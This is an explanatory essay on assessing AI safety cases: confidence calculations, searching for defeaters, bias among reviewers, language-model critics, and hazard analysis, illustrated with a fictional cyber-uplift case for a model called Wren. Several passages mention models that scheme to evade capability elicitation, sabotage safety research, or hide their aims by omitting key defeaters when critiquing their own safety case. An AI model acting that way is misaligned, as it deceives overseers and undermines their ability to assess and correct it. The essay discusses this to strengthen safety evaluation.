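| Confidence in each of the seven components | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
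|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

A complete safety case would have many more components. If it had 100, multiplying 99.3% confidence in each would give only about 50% overall, and the developer would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

Even 95% confidence in an argument is not much when the possible harm is severe. If the stated risk is one in a million and the risk given a flaw is one in 100, a 5% chance that the argument is flawed brings the total risk to about one in 2,000, by the same formula as before.

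Adding up the doubts about each component gives a minimum for overall confidence, however the components are related. The overall doubt equals this sum only if no two components can fail together. Barrett and colleagues wrongly say that it does so when the components are independent. In practice, components often fail together, as monitoring and shutdown might if they depend on the same team and budget. Seven components with 95% confidence each could therefore have an overall confidence anywhere from 65%, if no two could fail together, to 95%, if they always held or failed together.

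*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, recommended multiplication for independent claims. In a December 2025 report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, the method's developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, say they "no longer recommend" either calculation for general use. The results are always very low for a large case, and the calculations take little account of how the argument works. Adding a relevant but slightly uncertain claim lowers the score, even if it makes the case more thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby now want assessors to ask why an argument has several sub-claims. If two sub-claims address the same worry in different ways, such as by running a program and by analysing its code, confidence in the main claim can be higher than in either sub-claim.

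### When a second argument helps

A second argument for the same conclusion can greatly reduce the doubt left by the first. Suppose each of two arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and either, if sound, would establish the stated risk. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk in the original example then falls from 11 in a million to about 1 in a million.

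But suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a single error undermines both. The total then rises to about 2 in a million, and the shared error accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt about the arguments. Shared causes, which make claims or arguments tend to hold or fail together, therefore raise confidence when every claim must hold but lower it when one sound argument would be enough.

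Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, by Giddings and Mangano, for using arguments that back each other up. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any tiny black holes the collider produced would decay almost at once. If that was wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays had still done no harm, so those made by the collider could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Known physics suggested that black holes that did not decay could not lose their charge either. If that was also wrong, either the black holes would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake about decay would not by itself defeat the argument about the stars, although an error in the shared physics could affect all three arguments.

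More small, separate tasks would not give Wren's developer this kind of support, even if another company ran them. The developer would do better to watch novices try to break into a realistic network with Wren's help. That experiment could also mislead, for instance if the novices gave up too easily, but it would not depend on the same assumption about the tasks.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai considered whether seven AI safety techniques might fail under each of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in the systems' abilities, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. This was a theoretical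 judgement, and they did not measure how often the techniques fail together.

### Probabilities from a panel of language models

All these calculations start from probabilities, and there is rarely any data to base them on. Nobody can look up, for example, how often an AI company follows its shutdown procedure under pressure. Barrett and colleagues tried getting such probabilities from language models, using a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own.

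The researchers set up 50 simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, and gave them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered each question in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. They averaged the estimates, giving more weight to experts whose answers had varied less between rounds.

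As a test, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes came after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is encouraging, but well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would give no indication of which events were more likely.

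Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from a published template for a cyberattack case. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being valid, including the possibility that developers would have an incentive not to shut a system down. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around attempts to bring out its abilities through further training.

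When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the answers changed by only a few percentage points. They considered this consistency an advantage over human judgement. But all 50 experts were the same model, trained on the same data, so they may have shared the same errors. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between 50 people who had studied the question separately. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining the models with human experts.

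### The dispute over numerical confidence

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods of calculating confidence. They slightly altered the inventors' published examples and checked whether the results still made sense. Nine methods gave results that didn't make sense in at least one case, and the other three had no suitable example to alter.

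In one test, an imaginary system had 21 hazards, with good evidence that its designers had dealt with each. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with almost entirely unfavourable evidence. The method's score for the whole system fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it. The score fell to 0.079, which counted as unacceptable.

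Another method gave 90% confidence in a system's safety when the assessor was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When the assessor was only 0.1% sure, the method still gave 86%.

Multiplying the components' confidence levels would avoid the first of these problems, because one component with 5% confidence brings the whole case down to 5% or less. But it can still give different answers when people divide the same hazards differently. Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids all of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. If they are right, the method is an improvement, but that does not show that assessors using it would reach accurate figures.

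Only two of the 12 methods had any evidence from users. For one, it was an experiment with 31 master's students, and for the other, a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway wanted researchers to test whether different assessors get similar results, whether acceptable rewordings of an argument change the score, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Similar results alone would not show that a method is useful, because a method that always reported "medium confidence" would produce them too. Graydon and Holloway also warned that numbers can look more trustworthy than the judgements behind them.

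People who work on safety cases are also mostly sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), a study based on interviews with 19 of them. Thirteen had a negative view of these methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion.

Defenders of numerical estimates point out that words can mislead too. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby give this example but also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on unjustifiably precise risk estimates despite their engineers' concerns about cold weather.

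A more modest defence is that producing the numbers helps people find weak steps, even if nobody should trust the total. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from SRI, the research institute where Rushby works, says that assessors should use the calculated doubt only to keep track of an argument's weak and strong parts and to compare arguments, not to make overall decisions. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60% confidence in the evidence about monitoring, 90% in that about updating the case and 80% in that about shutting down. Raising the first figure to 90% would increase the product by half, while raising the second to 100% would increase it by only about a ninth, so the developer should work on monitoring first.

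This defence is convincing, but a developer could get much of the benefit by ranking the steps from weakest to strongest, without calculating anything. The defence also holds only for doubts that somebody has thought to include. If the staff feel 99% sure about what the tasks represent but are wrong, they will use their numbers to look for problems elsewhere.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes recording belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, so that readers can distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. It illustrates the approach with one simple example.

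### Could AI companies reach very high confidence?

Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach 99.3% confidence in claims about what people or AI systems will do. They leave open whether any practical method could give the confidence needed for the most serious harms. But they worked with a chain of claims that all had to hold, and they expect that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence. A developer could also put a probability in the claim itself, such as "the chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion is at most 1%". This is easier to be confident in than a claim of no risk, but a decision-maker then has to accept the stated risk as well as the doubt about the argument.

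Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will manage this in the next few years for systems that outperform the best human experts. Part of their argument is about scheming. Suppose every available test looks good and the estimated chance that a model is scheming has fallen to 3%. To get the risk of a catastrophe down to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence that reduced the risk another twelvefold. It might argue that its monitoring would stop a scheming model, but it would have built that monitoring in a hurry and could not be sure of the assumptions behind it. The researchers accept that the model may well be safe, but they doubt that anyone could show this to the required standard, and they expect companies facing competition to continue anyway.

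Some people are more hopeful because they think earlier AI systems could do years of safety research in a few months. Sceptics reply that a company would first need good evidence that those systems were not sabotaging the research. Otherwise the new safety case would share an error with the safety case for the earlier systems.

No published safety case settles this question yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) works through an example for a company called RobotCorp, which includes Google DeepMind's inability argument as supporting evidence. The paper describes the example as "still too immature" for Assurance 2.0 to produce any estimate of confidence.

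## How can developers search for reasons why their own argument fails?

A confidence estimate covers only the doubts that somebody has thought of, so a developer has to look for doubts before making the estimate. A safety case's writers know it best, but their task is to show that the system is safe, which can stop them from noticing why it might not be.

### The objection that safety cases invite bias

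Leveson's objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) centres on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is, and they can nearly always find some, even if the system is dangerous.

In their 2025 study of confidence, Barrett and colleagues call writing a safety case an example of *motivated reasoning*, which is reasoning influenced by a motive. Wanting an accurate answer is a harmless motive, but a developer that hopes to release its model wants one particular answer. It may then test the model on tasks that are unlikely to bring out a dangerous ability, even if nobody intends to cheat.

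The two problems overlap but need different remedies. A reviewer with no stake in the release can still show confirmation bias if she believes from the start that the model is weak. A company can remove a reviewer's motive by paying her the same whatever she finds, but that does not change what she already believes.

Safety engineers disagree about whether other methods avoid the bias. In a 2014 discussion on a system safety mailing list, Leveson argued that a developer who must follow a specific process avoids it, because the developer does not choose what information to give the regulator. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if the bias was so serious, the engineers who assess civil aircraft did not suffer from it too. The later 737 MAX crashes suggest that these engineers can suffer from it. Boeing had no safety case to defend, and FAA guidance allowed its assumption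 about how pilots would react, but the assumption was wrong.

Leveson is right that a fixed list of required tests makes it harder to leave out an unfavourable result, but somebody still has to choose the assumptions, and frontier AI has no established list of sufficient tests. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) considered the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism of safety cases, but thought all safety activities could face similar questions. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, was more pessimistic, writing that it may be impossible to produce a case free of the bias.

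In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby accept this danger and reply that the search for doubts must be part of the safety case. Good outside reviewers guard against bias, but they usually arrive late and only occasionally. Developers should therefore look for defeaters at every step and document them, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. The case is finished when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. Smaller doubts can remain if the developer has examined and consciously accepted them.

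This standard has a weakness, because nobody can be sure they have found every doubt. A developer can show only that it searched hard, so how it searched matters a great deal.

### How to search

Developers can start their search with the different ways a claim can lose its support. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. An *undercutting* defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a method that also includes *undermining* defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the evidence, and uses "undercutting" only for faults in an inference.

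Suppose engineers claim in a safety case that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry because it carried one last year. A new crack in the main beam rebuts the claim. Finding out that the weighbridge was faulty undermines the evidence. If the river has since washed away soil from the foundations, that undercuts the inference, because last year's crossing no longer supports a conclusion about this year. In the last two cases, the engineers need new support for their claim, even if nobody has shown that the bridge is weak.

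To search the evidence, the writers ask how likely they would be to see it if the claim were false. *Assurance 2.0* gives the example of a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so the writers have to establish that it passed N tests in a row. One measure of how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite is

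(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

where E is the evidence and C the claim. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that fits both possibilities and negative for evidence against the claim. If a harmless model has a 95% chance of a low test score and a dangerous one has a 90% chance, the measure is only about 0.03. If the dangerous model has a 10% chance, it is about 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such figures. They recommend asking the question and answering it with "low", "medium" or "high".

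Developers can look for gaps in an inference by assuming that every sub-claim is true and asking how the main claim could still be false. Each answer points to a condition missing from the argument. For example, a case that argues a system is safe because its developer has dealt with hazards A, B and C also needs evidence that there are no other hazards.

Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist for AI safety cases about cyberattacks. One item is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, since "uplift" might mean more in the main claim than in the claims supporting it. A colleague can check that by reading the document. Another item is whether the writers have acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable, but a team could truthfully say yes without having learned anything.

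The writers then record each defeater and how they dealt with it. If they refute it, the argument stands. If the defeater holds, they have to change the system or the argument. If they can't fully refute or fix it, they must assess the remaining doubt and decide whether to accept it. Until the writers resolve a defeater, Barrett and colleagues treat the affected claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. They leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. The answer plausibly depends on how severe the test was. Confidence should rise if the argument survives an experiment it could easily have failed, but not if it only survives a far-fetched objection.

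A team with dozens of defeaters also has to decide where to begin. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that challenge a step of reasoning, followed by those that would force large changes to the system or the argument. They rank the rest by a score:

score = (weighted probability + weighted impact) / weighted effort

Probability is the chance that the defeater is valid, impact is how much confidence would rise if the team refuted it, and effort is the work needed to settle it. Starting with the fundamental problems saves work, because a large change to the argument can make smaller doubts irrelevant.

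The score has a flaw, because it adds probability and impact. If effort and weights are equal, a trivial defeater with a 90% chance of being valid and an impact of 0.01 ranks above a serious one with a 30% chance and an impact of 0.5, by 0.91 to 0.80. Multiplying probability by impact gives 0.009 and 0.15, which puts the serious one well ahead. A team could also correct the order by giving impact much more weight.

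The last step is to write a counter-case. *Assurance 2.0* suggests giving this task to a different team, whose viewpoint might produce unexpected defeaters. The team can begin by inverting the original case and defending the defeaters that its writers thought they had dealt with. Its task is easier in one respect, because a single strong defeater is enough. A separate counter-case may also raise objections unrelated to the original argument. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful counter-cases were when they proposed them in 2020.

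### Three defeaters in Wren's case

In the fictional safety case for Wren, the developer argues that the model gives novices no meaningful help with cyberattacks because it solved 2 of 40 test tasks (5%), below a limit of 20%. Suppose the developer searches for defeaters and finds three.

| Defeater | Kind | What the staff find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring software may reject correct solutions. | Undermining | An engineer reads the 38 failed attempts and finds one correct solution. The score rises to 3 of 40. | The case survives with a corrected figure. |
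| The testers gave Wren one attempt at each task, but users can keep trying. | Undermining | With ten attempts at each task, Wren solves 5 of 40. | The case survives, with some doubt about users who try hundreds of times. |
| The 20% limit comes from models that could only give advice, but Wren can run programs. | Undercutting | Nobody can give a reason why the limit suits Wren. | The case fails. |

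Under Barrett and colleagues' ordering, the staff should start with the limit, because it supports the step from "Wren solves few tasks" to "Wren gives no meaningful help". Without that step, even a perfectly measured score does not support the top-level claim. The staff would probably prefer to start with the scoring software, which takes an engineer two days.

The failure of the case does not show that Wren is dangerous. To find out whether it is, the developer asks colleagues from another department to write a counter-case arguing that Wren gives novices meaningful help. They start with the 2 tasks that Wren solved, which the original writers had treated as negligible. In one, Wren read a public description of a weakness and wrote a working program to exploit it. The colleagues argue that most novices get stuck at this step.

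Their argument leads to an experiment. Twelve people with no security training try to break into a practice network, six with Wren's help and six without. Four of the six with Wren succeed, and none of the others do. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without Wren, the chance of all four being in the group with Wren would be only 3%. The experiment is small, but the developer bears the burden of proof and now has evidence that rebuts its claim. It can postpone the release, or add safeguards and write a new case that relies on them.

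### Who should look for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, and the writers revise the safety case after each one. In the first round, the writers, who should come from varied professional backgrounds, hold regular sessions to criticise their own argument. Experts from elsewhere in the company then look for further reasons why the argument might fail, and people outside the company do the same in the third round.

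The people who wrote the safety case know why they made each choice and can easily fix a problem while the case is still a draft. Colleagues from another team know how the company works and have access to its records, but they may share its beliefs and also want the system released. Outsiders are more likely to question those beliefs, but they may need weeks to understand the system and can examine only what the company shows them.

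Barrett and colleagues compare this arrangement to a trial, where a defence lawyer can argue one-sidedly because a prosecutor argues the other side. They expect the opposing biases to cancel out, or at least to correct each other substantially. To show what critics can add, they cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited the reviewers' different mindset, particularly that they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

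The comparison leaves out an important part of a trial, the judge. If the executive who decides on the release also wants it to go ahead, the critics' arguments may have little effect however good they are. Opposing motives also can't correct a belief that both sides share. If a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both trust a faulty fingerprint test, neither will challenge it.

The company therefore needs an arbiter who does not answer to the team that wants the release. It should also choose some critics for their different expertise, and some because they have no stake in the result. For Wren, someone who investigates real break-ins would probably be more useful than a third expert on testing AI models.

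### Do techniques against bias work?

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting findings about whether it deters murder. People normally rate the study that agrees with them more highly. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same study the same rating if it had found the opposite. Asking this question reduced the bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

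In a second experiment, participants chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality. People tend to choose questions that will confirm what they expect. Materials that drew attention to the opposite possibility again reduced this tendency more than an instruction to be fair did.

A developer could ask the same question about its own tests. If Wren had solved 12 of the 40 tasks, would the staff have objected that the tasks were too artificial? If so, the objection applies equally to a score of 2. The question would also have been useful in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, where the company followed up only with the five whose answers suggested that its model might replace a junior researcher.

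However, the participants were judging a social issue and a stranger's personality, and the researchers measured bias, not whether people reached the truth. Asking for too many objections can also have the opposite effect. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either 2 or 10 ways a historical conflict could have ended differently. Those asked for 10 found the task difficult, and the actual outcome then seemed more inevitable to them. Requiring every safety case to list at least ten defeaters could similarly leave the writers more confident than before.

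In a *pre-mortem*, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. *Back to the Future*, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, found that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it was certain, and that placing the event in the past made little difference. The study examined the number and kind of reasons, not whether they were correct. Gary Klein, the psychologist who developed the pre-mortem, nevertheless cited it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

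Barrett and colleagues recommend pre-mortems and suggest asking, "If our safety case failed, what would be the most likely reason why?" Going by the 1989 study, a version that treats the failure as certain might work better, such as "Our safety case has failed. Why?"

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the complete technique with 178 people, who assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as writing a critique or listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if the plan was worse than people thought. But a technique that lowered confidence in all plans, good or bad, would produce the same result, so the experiment does not show that pre-mortems help people distinguish good plans from bad ones.

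Intelligence agencies use a more elaborate technique called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and evidence, then marks in a table how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. She favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, because evidence that fits every explanation cannot help her choose between them.

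Trials of this technique have been disappointing. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not, on a task where the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

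In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) also compared analysts who used the technique with others from the same cohort. Those who didn't use it were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities statistically so that they added up properly, and then averaging them across analysts, worked much better and reduced the average error by 61%.

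None of these experiments involved a safety case, and they give little reason to expect that a technique will make a biased team impartial. The case for searching for defeaters is stronger, because a search can succeed even if everyone involved remains biased, provided that one of them finds the right defeater and somebody has to answer it. For example, once somebody points out that the 20% limit comes from weaker models, others can check whether this is true.

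### Keeping a useful record

Teams often record defeaters in ways that aren't useful later. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) observed in *Defeater Cards* that several published defeaters were too general to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a standard card for each defeater that records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, the assumptions behind it, how the developer has responded, and the risk that remains.

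The researchers based the card on 16 criteria for good documentation, which they drew from a review of 46 papers. They then filled in cards for a small drone and for a device made of DNA, and published 12 more from seven systems. These examples show that people can use the card in very different fields. But the researchers wrote the examples themselves and left tests with other users for later, so the examples don't show that the card helps anyone find defeaters or make better decisions.

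The drone example also shows that a completed card can contain a doubtful step. The card records that the drone was more than 1.5 seconds late in starting to avoid an obstacle on two of eight test flights, and counts this as breaking a 2-second limit. That follows only if other parts of the response took up the remaining time, and the card does not mention them. A reader can notice this gap because the card gives the figures.

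A record like this is probably most valuable when the staff change. Suppose Wren's developer accepts the doubt about users who try hundreds of times, because each attempt is slow and expensive. A year later, the next model is ten times cheaper to run. A new employee can see that the reason no longer holds if it is written on the card, but not if the doubt was only marked "accepted".

Gohar and colleagues warn of *defeater hacking*, in which a developer leaves out defeaters, misclassifies them, or selects convenient ones to make its case look robust. A standard card cannot prevent this, and having many cards may even make such a case more convincing. Gohar and colleagues suggest outside assessment, and software that extracts possible defeaters from logs and records of past failures.

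### Language models as critics

A language model can propose defeaters for every claim in a safety case within seconds. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test that gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, with no other information about the systems. One case concerned the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and had 61 claims and 103 defeaters that people had already written. The other concerned a drone's battery, and had 6 claims and 20 defeaters. Two researchers separately judged whether the model had found each of the 123 defeaters, and their judgements agreed closely.

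GPT-3.5 fully identified more than half of the defeaters in each case and partly identified more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123 (14%). When the researchers asked for more ideas about the battery, it also produced five feasible defeaters that the human analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power while dodging repeated interference, such as the bird attacks that drones sometimes face.

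These figures measure how many known defeaters the model found, not what share of its suggestions was useful, so a model can score well by making a very large number of suggestions. The researchers mention that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters about budget constraints, but do not count them. Suppose a model makes 10 suggestions for each of 61 claims and an engineer needs 15 minutes to assess each suggestion. The work would take about 150 hours, which might be worthwhile if 60 of the 610 suggestions were good but not if only 2 were.

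The misses are also more worrying than the total suggests, because GPT-3.5 had trouble with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The human analysts, but not GPT-3.5, asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it. The belief that Wren's 40 tasks represent real attacks is the same sort of assumption, so a critic with this weakness could list many defeaters and still miss the most important one.

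GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to what current models would miss. A developer can test a current model by planting known faults in a safety case, including some unstated assumptions, and recording how many the model finds and how many of its other suggestions are worth pursuing. The developer should also avoid relying on the model that the safety case is about, because if that model were hiding its aims, it would have a reason to leave out the defeater that mattered.

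### What the search misses

A pre-mortem can't bring out a doubt that none of the participants can conceive of. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test could have held one and still overlooked the reaction with lithium-7, because they believed this part of the fuel would contribute almost nothing. A developer working on a new kind of model may be in the same position, since nobody has yet seen how such a model fails.

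A developer can at least estimate how many findable defeaters remain. Suppose two teams search the same case separately. One finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations, and software engineers have used it for faults in programs.

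The estimate is reliable only if the teams work independently and every defeater is about equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious defeaters and miss the obscure ones, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Two teams with identical lists would conclude that nothing was left, even if the lists matched only because the teams had the same training. The method is therefore better at showing that a search is unfinished than that it is complete.

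But a thorough search can produce a list so long that readers overlook the defeater that matters. An executive who reads that the staff have resolved 197 of 200 defeaters may feel reassured, but she can't judge whether she should be without knowing what the other three are. In Wren's case, the staff could truthfully report that they had answered two defeaters out of three. Listing a defeater also doesn't answer it, as Google DeepMind's outside reviewers complained.

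The summary for the decision-maker should therefore leave out the count and list the few defeaters that would change the decision if they were valid, with the answer to each and who still disagrees. For Wren, one sentence would be enough: "We have no reason to believe that the 20% limit is safe for a model that can run programs."

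## How can developers check the models and definitions a safety case rests on?

People who search for defeaters usually start from an argument that somebody has already written, so they tend to accept its picture of the system and the meaning of its terms. A developer can catch some errors earlier, by checking the picture and the terms before it writes the argument. Engineers in older industries do this routinely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out a simplified version of their process for a system such as an autopilot:

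1. Describe the surroundings in which the system will work, including people and other equipment.
2. State what the system should do there.
3. Look for circumstances in which it could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements, including how rarely each failure may happen.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
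8. Write the safety case.

Engineers repeat the early steps as the design changes. If they add a fire extinguisher to an electronics bay, for example, they must consider what happens when the extinguisher fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that a failure in step 7 has never caused an accident in a modern aircraft, even though engineers mostly use simple methods for that step, such as testing and code review. They trace the accidents to failures in step 5, and sometimes in earlier steps, and give the 737 MAX as an example. They offer no count of accidents to support this. The pattern may be different in AI, where developers still make many errors in building and testing. But if the claim is even roughly right, most of the danger in a mature industry lies in the first five steps.

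### Define the harm

The developer of the fictional model Wren claimed that it "gives novices no meaningful help with cyberattacks". Nobody could test this claim, because nobody had said what "meaningful" meant. (Google DeepMind's case had the same problem with "severe harm".)

Suppose the developer starts again and defines the harm as a break-in to a real organisation's network by someone who could not have managed it without Wren. It then needs a *safety property*, a statement about the system that observations could show to be false. The staff propose this one: "With Wren's help, fewer than 2% of novices who try can break into a practice network like that of a small business."

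The score of 2 out of 40 tasks is no longer direct evidence for the claim, since it doesn't measure what novices can do. To measure that, the staff would have to watch novices try. If 150 novices tried and all failed, the staff could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 2%. In the earlier experiment for the counter-case, only six people had Wren's help. Even if all six had failed, the staff could only have concluded, with the same confidence, that the rate was below about 39%.

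The new property is also flawed, because it limits only each person's chance of success. If 100,000 novices try, a 2% success rate means 2,000 break-ins. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale, so the developer should also limit the total number of break-ins. Keeping the total below ten would require a success rate below 1 in 10,000. To show this by experiment alone, the developer would have to test about 30,000 novices and see them all fail. The developer therefore knows before testing that it will need another kind of argument.

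### Draw the system around the model

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it considers software only as part of a particular aircraft, because the same software can be harmless in one machine and deadly in another. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, complex systems often fail because people draw the system's boundary around the equipment, or in AI around the algorithm, and leave out the people and services it works with.

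The original context for Wren mentioned the model, a public chat service and users without security training. A fuller drawing would add:

- the tool with which Wren runs programs
- its memory of earlier conversations
- the filters on its answers, and the staff who read the conversations they flag
- the free attack software that users can already download
- the process by which the developer sends out updates.

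The 40 tasks covered only the model and its tool, working on one small computer. Each addition raises a question outside their scope: whether Wren's memory of earlier steps lets a user spread an attack over several weeks, whether staff read a flagged conversation before or after the break-in, and whether one faulty update could switch off the filters for everybody.

No drawing can include everything, so the staff should also record what they left out and who is responsible for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests that reviewers ask, "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" Wren's case fails this test because it looked convincing only while the boundary left out networks.

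### List the hazards before choosing an argument

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and its *risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A developer that first decides to make an inability argument will tend to think of hazards that a lack of ability would prevent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* criticises Google DeepMind for making the inability argument in its safety case without first listing the ways harm could happen.

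Wren's staff list four hazards and only then ask how to argue about each.

| Hazard | What the developer does | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Wren attacks an outside network from the developer's own servers. | Removes the network connection from the tool that runs programs | The design prevents it |
| Wren writes a working attack program for a novice. | Filters requests and closes suspicious accounts | Safeguards |
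| Wren teaches a novice to use existing attack software. | Compares novices who have Wren with novices who have only a search engine | Inability, if Wren makes no difference |
| Wren gives an honest administrator a command that damages her network. | Tests Wren on ordinary maintenance and has it recommend a backup first | Reliability and safeguards |

The order in which developers deal with a hazard also matters. As Feakins and colleagues explain, safety engineers first try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Staff record these steps and decisions in a *hazard log*, which shows what each person still has to do.

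Eliminating a hazard usually also gives the developer a better argument. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two ways to show that a civil nuclear reactor will not explode like a bomb. Engineers could calculate that such an explosion is very unlikely, or point out that the core doesn't contain enough of the right material. The second argument is much stronger. Removing Wren's network connection likewise gives the developer a stronger argument, provided that somebody tests whether the connection is gone.

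The last row of the table describes a case with no attacker. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers and governments pay too little attention to such cases. In their view, the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul concentrated on malicious users of very powerful future systems. Systems that are merely "good enough" could also cause unemployment, worse work and mistrust of institutions without anybody meaning harm. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to study representative uses as well as the worst imaginable ones.

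A developer can reasonably give priority to catastrophes, because they are irreversible and because a safety case that covered every social effect of AI would never be finished. But the developer should state this choice openly and list the other hazards, so that readers don't mistake a case about catastrophes for one about safety in general.

### State where each representation holds

Every test or limit in a safety case represents something in the real world, but only under certain conditions. A developer can avoid repeating NASA's error with the Crater equation by writing down, next to each test or limit, the range in which it is valid and an observation that would show it no longer applies.

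| What the staff used | What it stands for | Where it holds | What would end its validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 test tasks | Real attacks | One weakness on one computer | A report of a novice combining weaknesses across a network |
| Ten attempts at each task | A persistent user | Up to ten attempts | Logs of users who try the same thing more often |
| The testers' instructions to Wren | The best that users can devise | Methods known on the test date | A published method that raises Wren's score |
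| The 20% limit | No meaningful help | Models that only give advice | A tool that lets the model act |

Filling in the last row would have shown the staff that the 20% limit never applied to Wren.

The staff can respond to a narrow range by testing more widely or by restricting the system. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers often "constrain the world to reflect our models". For example, Wren's chat service could stop a user after ten attempts at the same problem, but a determined user might open a second account.

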